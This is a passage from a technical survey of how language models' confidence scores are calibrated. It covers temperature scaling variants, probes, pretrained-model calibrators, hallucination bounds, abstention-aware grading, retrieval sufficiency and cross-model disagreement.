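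*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports contrary evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU itself. Variety in the training data may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, earlier work found that probes trained on one task did not generalize to others, but training on more than 40 varied datasets helped. P(IK) likewise did better on GSM8K after training on more tasks.

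A probe can also succeed without detecting hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that in the usual setting, where the model writes its own answer, ten simple features of the answer's text predict correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes. Crude automatic grading of the answers can also create a probe signal that persists when the probe is tested on other data.

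To rule this out, the same study uses a task in which an ant moves around a grid and a candidate answer states where it ends up. The wrong candidates are the true endpoints of other paths, so the candidate alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct, and a control given only the candidate scores exactly 0.5, chance level. On short paths, which the model can partly work out, the probe reached 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a score read from the model's output. On paths too long for the model to track, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. In this task, the hidden state held clearly more information than the output only where the model had computed part of the answer.

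### A temperature for each token

Hidden states can also be used to choose a temperature. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that a single T works poorly for language models because only a few tokens in a reply contain the answer or a fact. Their method, Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS), adds a small network that predicts a T for every token from the last hidden states. As with a single T, the most likely token stays the same.

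They trained the network on general instructions with replies written by GPT-4. For a vocabulary of V tokens with rescaled probabilities $p_i$, the loss on a token whose reference value is y is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\ln p_y & \text{if the model's top token is } y \\ -\dfrac{\alpha}{V}\sum_i \ln p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line rewards confidence when the top token matches the reference. The second applies when it doesn't match, and is lowest when all tokens are equally likely, so it pushes T up. The weight α balances the two. A token counts as "wrong" here if it differs from GPT-4's wording, which is only loosely related to being factually wrong.

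The table gives results for two Llama 2 chat models on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column is a(1 − a), the Brier score a model with accuracy a on that dataset would get by stating a as its confidence on every question.

| Model and questions | ECE, single T | ECE, ATS | Brier, single T | Brier, ATS | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
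| 7B, MMLU | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.295 | 0.227 | 0.249 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.224 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.463 | 0.264 | 0.218 |
| 13B, MMLU | 0.175 | 0.092 | 0.235 | 0.211 | 0.249 |
| 13B, TriviaQA | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.218 |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 0.443 | 0.192 | 0.418 | 0.267 | 0.233 |

ATS has the lower ECE in every row, but it is hard to say whether it improves discrimination because Xie and colleagues don't report AUROC. On TriviaQA with the 13B model, ATS has about the same ECE as a single T but a worse Brier score, which suggests that it separates right from wrong answers less well there. On TruthfulQA, both models would have done better by giving every answer the same confidence.

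The single T in this comparison was also at a disadvantage, because Xie and colleagues fitted it to all the tokens of the same GPT-4 replies, not to answers marked right or wrong. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) fitted a single T for the same 7B model on some MMLU subjects and tested it on others. The average ECE fell from 0.260 to 0.119, about as low as with ATS. The two studies average over subjects differently, so the comparison is rough, but most of the advantage of ATS on MMLU may come from comparing it with a badly fitted T.

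### A temperature for each task

Shen and colleagues' own method, Thermometer, predicts one temperature T for a whole task from unlabelled questions. A small network takes the model's last hidden state for each question and outputs a number, and T is the average of these numbers across the task. They trained the network on labelled questions from other tasks to minimize the log loss at the predicted temperatures, with a mild preference for values near 1. They tested it on each of MMLU's 57 subjects after training on the other 56.

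| Llama 2 Chat 7B on MMLU | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.260 | 0.191 | 1.760 |
| One T from the other subjects | 0.119 | 0.166 | 1.253 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.162 | 1.220 |
| T fitted with the subject's own labels | 0.062 | 0.161 | 1.205 |

Thermometer closes about 70% of the gap in ECE between a borrowed T and one fitted to the subject's own labels. It replaces only a small labelling effort, because fitting T to the subject's own labels works better once there are more than about thirty.

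The predicted temperatures transferred fairly well. Those from the 7B model also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B models in the same family. A Thermometer trained on BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, improved calibration on MMLU, and the reverse also worked. The gain over a borrowed T was less reliable. Within BIG-bench, Thermometer was no better than a borrowed T for Llama 2, allowing for noise, but for FLAN-T5-XL it had the lower ECE on 20 of 23 tasks. On free-form questions, its average ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.071 for the borrowed T and 0.029 for a T fitted with labels.

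All questions in a task share one T, so Thermometer leaves discrimination within the task almost unchanged. It uses the hidden states to estimate how overconfident the model tends to be on this kind of material. When Shen and colleagues let T vary from question to question, calibration got slightly worse.

### Features of the question and answer

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tried a correction that needs no hidden states. It uses decision trees whose inputs are the answer's probability and four other features: how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidate answers, how improbable the question's text is under the model, and the lengths of the input and the output. They trained the trees with log loss on some question sets and tested them on others, using UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters.

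| Test questions | ECE, no correction | ECE, single T | ECE, trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| Harder multiple choice | 0.144 | 0.075 | 0.088 |
| Answers taken from a passage | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.103 |

The trees used everything the single T used and more, but they beat it only on the last row, and only slightly. With the 11-billion-parameter version, they raised the ECE on the first set from 0.034 to 0.065. This is probably because extra features let a correction learn peculiarities of its training questions. Jiang and colleagues measured only accuracy and ECE, so they could have missed an improvement in discrimination. The models are also long out of date.

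### Using the pretrained model as a calibrator

Post-training often makes a well-calibrated pretrained model overconfident, but for open models the pretrained version is usually still available. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use it in place of labels. They give both versions the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions and choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's.

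This works badly when the two versions prefer different answers. Suppose a question has two options and the pretrained model gives 30% to the one that the post-trained model prefers. No temperature can bring the post-trained model's probability for that option below 50%, so the closest match is an infinite T. If enough questions are like this, the fitted T is too high and the scores are too low. Luo and colleagues' method, DACA, therefore fits T only on questions where the two versions agree. They also claim that, with any number of options, T must be infinite if the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's preferred option less than an equal share. This fails for three options. With post-trained logits of 3, 2 and −5 and pretrained probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, the best T is about 6.

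For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, DACA cut the average ECE from 23.7% to 8.6%, while a temperature fitted with labels for each subject reached 9.8%. The reference model need not be an earlier version of the model being calibrated. With the pretrained Gemma 3 12B as reference, DACA cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

These results fit the idea that post-training mostly sharpens probabilities, which Kadavath and colleagues' T of 2.5 also suggested. But pure sharpening never changes which answer is most likely, so wherever the two versions disagree, post-training did more than sharpen. DACA excludes those cases when it fits T but still applies T to them. Like Thermometer, it can do very little for discrimination.

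*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a new score for each answer. The post-trained model writes the answer, and the score is the average probability that the pretrained model gives to the answer's tokens. A variant that takes less compute trains a linear map, without labels, from the post-trained model's last hidden states to the pretrained model's, then passes the mapped states through the pretrained model's output layer. The table shows the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the datasets except MMLU have free-form answers.

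| Questions | No correction | Pretrained model's score | Linear map | T fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Both variants recover a good deal of calibration without labels, but a single temperature fitted with labels had a lower ECE in 11 of the 12 free-form comparisons across three models. The pretrained model's scores are badly calibrated on some of these datasets, so copying them also reproduces their error.

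Because the pretrained model's score is not a function of the original one, it can also improve discrimination. There is a hint of this on MMLU, where its Brier score was 0.147 and DACA's was 0.180, even though their ECEs were within 0.01 of each other. The newest method of this kind, *SupportCal* (2026), goes back to fitting a single T against the pretrained model and uses pretrained references to weight each example.

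### When the score holds almost no information

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, study what happens when a score has little to do with correctness. Most uncertainty scores, such as entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over next tokens, describe the model's behaviour and serve only as proxies for being right. Srey and colleagues call it proxy failure when such a score stops separating right answers from wrong ones. They prove that this must happen when the score holds little information. If p is the share of right answers, then

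$$\left|\mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac12\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;S)}{2p(1-p)}}$$

The proof compares the distribution of scores among right answers with the distribution among wrong ones. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of scores.

1. If both distributions were the same, the AUROC would be 0.5. Replacing one with the other changes it by at most δ, so the AUROC is within δ of 0.5.
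2. The distribution for right answers differs from the overall distribution by (1 − p)δ, and the distribution for wrong answers differs from it by pδ.
3. The mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two from the overall distribution. Pinsker's inequality puts each divergence at no less than twice the squared difference. Hence I(Y; S) ≥ 2p(1 − p)²δ² + 2(1 − p)p²δ² = 2p(1 − p)δ², which gives the bound.

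The bound is informative only for scores that are nearly useless. For scores A in the first section, which hold 0.093 nats, it allows an AUROC of up to 0.99, but the actual value is 0.755. When half the answers are right, the bound guarantees an AUROC below 0.6 only if the score holds less than 0.005 nats.

Srey and colleagues also construct a case in which this happens to entropy. A right and a wrong answer differ at one key word, and everything after it is routine text that the model continues with equal ease, so the entropy is the same for both. This proves that such a model can exist, but it doesn't prove that real models behave this way.

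Their remedy, Truth Anchoring, trains a small network on labelled answers to convert one score into a probability of being right. Unlike temperature scaling, it can bend or reverse the order of the scores. They tested it on ten kinds of score, five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. These four cases show the range of outcomes:

| Model, questions and score | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
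|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B, TriviaQA, entropy | 0.253 | 0.143 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PopQA, change between layers | 0.444 | 0.060 | 0.185 | 0.815 |
| Ministral 3 8B, TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.476 | 0.099 | 0.554 | 0.747 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SciQ, P(True) | 0.381 | 0.026 | 0.482 | 0.481 |

The entropy score already ranked answers well, so the correction improved only its calibration. For the score in the second row, which measures how hidden states change from layer to layer, the correction almost exactly reversed the ranking, moving the result from 0.185 to 0.815, which is exactly 1 − 0.185. A score that is reliably backwards is informative, though Srey and colleagues count this as proxy failure. Semantic entropy looked nearly useless, but a nonlinear correction revealed a useful pattern in it. P(True) on SciQ is the real failure, because after the correction it is well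 calibrated but still no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Srey and colleagues say that restoring discrimination in such a case takes further information. Combining two different scores helped, and so did using the text. On Ministral 3 8B, a rival method that also uses a language encoder raised the average AUROC by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for Truth Anchoring, although it improved calibration less. With only 32 labels, Truth Anchoring still lowered the ECE substantially on TriviaQA and SciQ, but average AUROC fell slightly on both.

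### What the model never encoded

Examining a model's internals can't recover information the model never had. If a false claim was common in the training data, the hidden state behind a wrong answer may look just like the one behind a right answer, leaving a probe nothing to detect. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what people say.

When a model never learned a fact, its hidden state can still show that the fact is missing. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and P(IK) was a suitably low 18%. It rose to 78%, with no further training, when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. P(IK) could indicate that the model lacked the fact, which the article then supplied.

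## The case that missing context has to be supplied

A fourth view of post-hoc calibration is that when the fact that decides a question is neither in the input nor in anything the model has learned, someone has to supply it. In the rodeo question, an added article contained the answer. Other ways to supply the fact are asking the user, calling a tool or consulting another model. Until then, the model should spread its probability over the possible answers or abstain.

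The software example shows what different kinds of new information are worth. Suppose users leave out the release number, 60% of the answers are right, a missed error wastes 20 minutes, and checking an answer takes 10 minutes. Suppose also that the documentation for the right release would raise accuracy to 90% for both releases.

| What is available | Average time lost per answer |
|---|---|
| A calibrated score of 0.6 for every answer | 8 minutes |
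| The release number, and so a score of 0.9 or 0.3 | 6 minutes |
| The documentation for the right release | 2 minutes |

The release number shows which answers to check, while the documentation makes more of the answers right. Rescaling the score does neither.

### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper argues that pretraining produces such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes, because some facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, the way it can work out the spelling of a new word from other words.

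How often this happens depends on how many people are missing from the training text, which can be estimated from the number who appear only once. Suppose each of N birthday statements concerns person c with probability $\mu_c$. The expected probability that the next statement concerns someone new is $\sum_c \mu_c(1-\mu_c)^N$. The expected share of statements about people who appear exactly once is $\sum_c \mu_c(1-\mu_c)^{N-1}$, which is almost the same when N is large. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $r_1$. It matters because it indicates how many birthdays the model never saw, even though the model may well have memorized those it saw once.

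For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \ge r_1 - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration explained below. In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear once, so one would expect an error rate of at least 20%. With 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the exact bound is lower, at 18.0% for 100 million training statements and 7.7% for one million. Below about 330,000 statements, it no longer guarantees any errors.

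To see what δ measures, suppose the model has memorized 80% of the birthdays users ask about, and the people in its training text always answer such questions. It could respond in two ways when it hasn't memorized the date.

- It guesses, giving each of the 365 dates the same probability. Nearly all these guesses are wrong, so 19.9% of its responses are false. But each date has a probability of 1/365 and is right 1/365 of the time, which is perfect calibration. Temperature scaling can't change these probabilities, because equal logits stay equal at every T.
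- It says "I don't know" and makes no errors. But it now abstains on 20% of the questions, which the people in the training text never did. This gives a δ of 0.2, and the lower bound on errors falls to zero.

δ is the gap between the model and its training text in the total probability of all responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero. If we multiply the probabilities of all those responses by a common factor and renormalize the whole distribution, the slope of the log loss at a factor of 1 has size δ, so a small rescaling would lower the loss unless δ is zero.

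The theorem shows that models calibrated to the training text must hallucinate, though it is sometimes taken to cover all calibrated models. A model that abstains whenever it lacks the fact can have perfectly calibrated scores for the answers it does give. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point with a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know".

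### Why producing true statements is harder than recognizing them

The birthday bound rests on a more general inequality, which comes from using the model to classify statements as true or false. The statements are an equal mixture of true ones, drawn with their frequencies in the training text, and false ones, picked at random from m possible ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/m. The accepted statements form a set U, which has probability p(U) under the text and $\hat p(U)$ under the model, so δ is the gap between the two. If the classifier gets a share e of the mixture wrong, 2e equals 1 − p(U) plus the share of false statements that fall in U.

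1. The model gives every false statement in U a probability above 1/m, so their share is at most the total probability the model gives them.
2. The other term, 1 − p(U), is at most 1 − $\hat p(U)$ + δ. The model's probability outside U goes partly to false statements and partly to true ones, which get at most 1/m each.
3. If there are k true statements, adding the two terms gives 2e ≤ err + k/m + δ, or

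$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2e - \frac{k}{m} - \delta$$

For someone missing from the training text, no classifier can tell the real birthday from the other 364 dates, so e is about 1/2. A model with δ = 0 must then get nearly every such birthday wrong.

The birthday theorem assumes that the answers are random and independent, that each answer can be written in only one way, that the training text has no errors, and that users' questions cover the same people in the same proportions as that text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the last three assumptions fail. The first assumption is restrictive because, although it fits birthdays, a model can often infer other facts, such as how a new software release behaves, from earlier examples. The theorem also covers only systems that work from the N training examples, so it doesn't apply to a model that looks up the birthday.

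*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* likewise concludes that calibration alone cannot eliminate fabricated answers about arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts. It recommends retrieving information, abstaining or asking a clarifying question.

### Abstention and the grading of tests

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, since it doesn't have to imitate the training text. It often fails to, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses when unsure, even with a 1/365 chance of being right, will on average outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. The count shows that this incentive to guess exists, but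 doesn't measure how much of the models' overconfidence it causes.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when p is above t, so abstaining is better below the threshold. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and a random birthday guess costs about 9 points on average. (At t = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3, not the 2 printed in the paper.)

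A model can follow this rule only if its scores are good. Suppose t = 0.75 in the software example. If the model gives everything a score of 0.95, it answers every question and averages −0.6 points. Temperature scaling lowers the score to 0.6, so the model avoids the losses by abstaining on everything and gets zero. It can earn points only if its scores separate the releases. With scores of 0.9 and 0.3, it answers only questions about the old release and averages 0.3 points.

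*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* traces the practice of abstaining when confidence falls below a threshold to a rule Chow published in 1970. Later work on "learning to defer" also considers the error rate of the expert who receives the question, since passing on a question about someone's birthday doesn't help if the expert doesn't know the date either.

### Whether retrieved documents are sufficient

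Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt. If the answer is still wrong, either the retrieved documents lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate these two cases in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient if someone could derive a plausible answer to the question from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

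This definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it can be applied while a system is running. It also means that a document with a false answer counts as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 115 difficult question-context pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of these labels. Checking only whether the context contained the correct answer matched 81%. The table shows how five models responded to the same questions, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without.

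| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context | Wrong share of answers given, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 78% |

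All five models abstained on at least half of the questions that gave them too little context. But when they answered, four were wrong more than 70% of the time. The sample is small, and all the models date from 2024.

Models also abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. Joren and colleagues suspect that any added text, useful or not, also makes models more confident.

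When the documents are insufficient, the model may still know the fact from training. On three larger question sets, GPT-4o answered between 44% and 61% of the questions correctly when the documents were insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions that it could have guessed, and in others the documents supplied one step and the model knew the rest. Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

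Joren and colleagues use a logistic regression to predict whether an answer is wrong from the model's own confidence and a second model's yes-or-no label for whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining several facts, this raised the accuracy of Gemma's answers by more than 10 percentage points over confidence alone when the system answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5 points when the system answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, a harder dataset of the same kind, the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight for Gemma, which answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly.

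Training a model to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Musique after changing the answer to "I don't know" in 20% of the training examples, all chosen from those with insufficient context. The model then abstained on only 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8% before fine-tuning, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning without any "I don't know" examples had eliminated abstention entirely, so the examples helped slightly.

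### Questions with several valid answers

Sometimes the missing context is what the user means. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Neither the question nor the answer reveals the mistake.

A clarifying question can supply this kind of context and show where the model's uncertainty comes from. Suppose a user asks when "the museum" opened, two museums fit the description, and the model gives two years a probability of 50% each. If the user names the museum and the model then gives one year 98%, the entropy of its answer falls from 0.69 to 0.10 nats, so most of the uncertainty came from the ambiguous question. If each year stays at 50%, the model lacks the fact, and a document has to supply it. Hou and colleagues (2024) and Walha and colleagues (2025) developed methods that use clarifications to separate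 these two sources of uncertainty.

Whether to ask for missing context depends on how much it would help. In the software example, knowing the release saved 2 minutes per answer, so asking for it is worthwhile if the exchange takes less than 2 minutes. If a missed error wasted only 12 minutes, asking would save nothing, because the programmer would do best to rely on every answer whatever the release.

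Clarification can't help when a question has several right answers however precisely one phrases it. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, study what this does to uncertainty estimates. Let p\* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's. The expected log loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$$

The entropy H(p\*) is the irreducible loss, and the divergence is the model's error, which averages to the sum of calibration and grouping loss. If a question has one right answer, H(p\*) is zero and the model's error is −ln p for that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely then has a large error, because it gives no single answer a high probability. This is why entropy and disagreement among samples work as warning signs on ordinary trivia questions.

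When a question has several valid answers, a model may be correct to spread probability across them. Suppose it gives three answers a probability of one third each. If the question asks for one component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen), that is close to ideal. If only one of the three answers is right, the error is ln 3, or 1.1 nats. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the model's distribution p can tell such cases apart. For any p over K answers, the error is zero if the true distribution p\* equals p, but at least ln K if the only correct answer is the one p makes least likely, since that answer has a probability of at most 1/K.

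To test this on real models, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of ambiguous questions, MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553). They approximated p\* by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. For example, Anna and Elsa are both princesses in *Frozen*, and their counts are 91 and 188. They then measured how often each estimate correctly ranks two questions by the size of the model's error, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The last row combines three models.

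| Estimate | TriviaQA, one answer | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probe on hidden states (small network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the estimates were in the wrong direction. The probes did slightly better than the other methods on MAQA\*, but like the other methods, they did far worse there than on TriviaQA.

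How much this result matters in practice depends on whether matching p\* is the right goal. A model that names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time never gives a wrong answer, yet its error by this measure is 0.88 nats. A method that fails to predict that error has not missed a false answer. How often Wikipedia mentions an answer is also a poor guide to some decisions. Tomov and colleagues ask which medication one should take for type 2 diabetes and treat the ambiguity as irreducible, but a doctor would get the missing context by asking about the patient's kidneys and other medicines, and would narrow the choice accordingly.

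### Asking other models

Another model may have learned a fact that the first one missed. Its answer still depends only on the question, so using it reduces the grouping loss from the earlier decomposition. Even if neither model has learned the fact, they may give different wrong answers, and that disagreement is a sign of possible error.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measures such differences from the text of the answers alone. It scores how similar two answers are in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. Self-disagreement is 1 minus the average similarity among a model's own answers. Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the whole group of models. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero self-disagreement, but if its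 answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to the group's, its total uncertainty is 0.7.

The group had five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says this simple choice worked better than more complex ways of assembling a group. To keep the comparison fair, the total uncertainty measure used two answers from each of the five models, and the self-disagreement measure used ten from one model. The table shows accuracy after the system abstains on the most uncertain 20% of questions, and the average error rate over all levels of abstention.

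| Questions | Accuracy, self-disagreement | Accuracy, total uncertainty | Average error, self-disagreement | Average error, total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 69.2% | 0.304 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 70.2% | 0.254 | 0.208 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.0% | 73.0% | 0.220 | 0.195 |
| XSum, summaries of news articles | 26.5% | 27.3% | 0.681 | 0.609 |

The average error fell on all ten tasks they tested, but the accuracy gains at this level of abstention were modest. AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to chance. The improvement was most useful where earlier methods are weakest, among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement. In that group, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than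 for right ones.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that the method works best when a question has one right answer, because models that know it agree, while wrong guesses vary. It works poorly on summaries, because two good ones can differ. Tomov and colleagues found the same contrast with a different measure of disagreement between models, whose score fell from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to chance on MAQA\*.

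Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks if they share training data. A false claim common in that data can lead all five models to the same wrong answer. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of disagreement is then too low an estimate of the uncertainty.

### Why added context still needs calibration

Defenders of calibration can reply that retrieval takes time and money, and that clarifying questions interrupt the user. Retrieved documents can also be wrong or distracting, and models sometimes ignore them. Joren and colleagues found that four of the five models they tested still gave wrong answers to 13% to 25% of questions with sufficient context. Kalai and colleagues add that search may not help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word, and that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

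A system also needs good scores to decide when to look for more context. Suppose that in the software example, fetching the documentation takes one minute and raises the chance of a right answer to 90%, while a missed error wastes 20 minutes. Fetching it is worthwhile if the current chance is below 85%, because a gain of more than 5 percentage points saves more than a minute on average.

| Score used to decide | When the system fetches the documentation | Average time lost per answer |
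|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for all | Never | 8 minutes |
| 0.6 for all, after temperature scaling | Always | 3 minutes |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | Only for the new release | 2.5 minutes |

Here, fitting a single temperature saves 5 minutes per answer because it shows that the model is wrong often enough to justify a search. A score that distinguishes the releases saves only another half-minute, because the search is quick. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues) surveys systems that use uncertainty this way, including agents that use it to decide when to call a tool or seek information.

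The temperature also has to be refitted once the documents are in the prompt. A temperature of 7.26 lowered a score of 0.95 to 0.6, which matched the 60% of answers that were right. If the documentation raises accuracy to 90% and the model still gives every answer 0.95, that temperature makes the scores far too low. The right value is then about 1.34.

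## How to tell overfitting from missing context

Anyone with an overconfident model has to decide whether to fit a temperature or look for missing facts. Defenders of post-hoc calibration mostly blame overfitting, which inflates the scores, while others blame facts that the model lacks. These explanations are largely compatible because they mostly account for different parts of the loss. Overfitting explains why scores are too high on average, while missing context explains why they still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones after recalibration.

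### Missing context alone need not cause miscalibration

Missing context lowers a model's discrimination, but the model can still be calibrated. In the software example, the model could be calibrated by giving every answer a confidence of 0.6, even without knowing which release the user has. Not knowing the release therefore doesn't explain why it gives 0.95.

Grouping the answers by the missing fact, which release the user has, reveals miscalibration. The score of 0.6 is 0.3 too low for the old release and 0.3 too high for the new one. A change in the mix of cases reveals it too. If the new release's share of the questions grows from half to 80%, only 42% of the answers are right, so 0.6 is 0.18 too high. A model can become badly overconfident this way without any overfitting. If its scores date from when everyone used the old release, it gives about 0.9, which is 0.3 too high once half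 the users have upgraded.

A model can be overconfident about a hidden fact even when a calibrated forecast is available, as a small chess study illustrates. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had language models play a variant in which a player can secretly change which piece the opponent must capture to win. On each turn, the model chose a move and gave each enemy piece a probability of being the hidden target. When it captured a piece to which it had given a probability above 50%, it was right in 1 of 62 cases. Spreading the probability evenly over the enemy pieces would have improved the Brier score on captures from 0.145 to 0.020.

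This evidence is weak because it comes from a single author and all 62 events come from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Captures are also a skewed sample, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the hidden target. No predictor Joshi tried reliably beat the even spread, and he did not test why the model was so confident.

### Why scores and outcomes cannot settle the cause

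As the cancer-risk example showed, you can't tell from scores and outcomes alone whether cases with the same score have different true probabilities, so you can't tell whether a model lacks a fact. Suppose every score is 0.95 and 60% of the answers are right. Each answer may have had a 60% chance of being right, or half may have had a 90% chance and half a 30% chance, depending on the release. The reliability diagram, the Brier score of 0.3625 and the improvement from recalibration are the same in both situations. Only supplying the release number distinguishes them, because it lowers the remaining loss in the second but not the first.

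More data of the same kind wouldn't help. We earlier compared a world in which every answer has a 60% chance of being right with one in which every outcome is fixed in advance. The same comparison works for any model if we replace the 60% with the share of right answers at each score. If the cases are independent, any given list of scores and outcomes has the same probability in both worlds. Anything computed from the list, including the ECE, the AUROC and the fitted temperature, therefore has the same distribution in both.

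A temperature that fixes the reliability diagram is therefore no evidence that overfitting caused the miscalibration. In the example, T = 7.26 calibrates the score perfectly whether or not the release matters. Guo and colleagues had better evidence for overfitting in their image networks, because they saw test log loss rise during training while test error was still falling.

### Tests that use more than the score

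It is also possible that the question includes the release number and the model does not use it, as in the original version of the software example. The table compares the three possibilities. In each, the model gives every answer a score of 0.95, and 60% of the answers are right.

| | Nothing more to know | Release missing from the question | Release in the question but ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
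| Brier score after recalibration | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| After also using everything in the question | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
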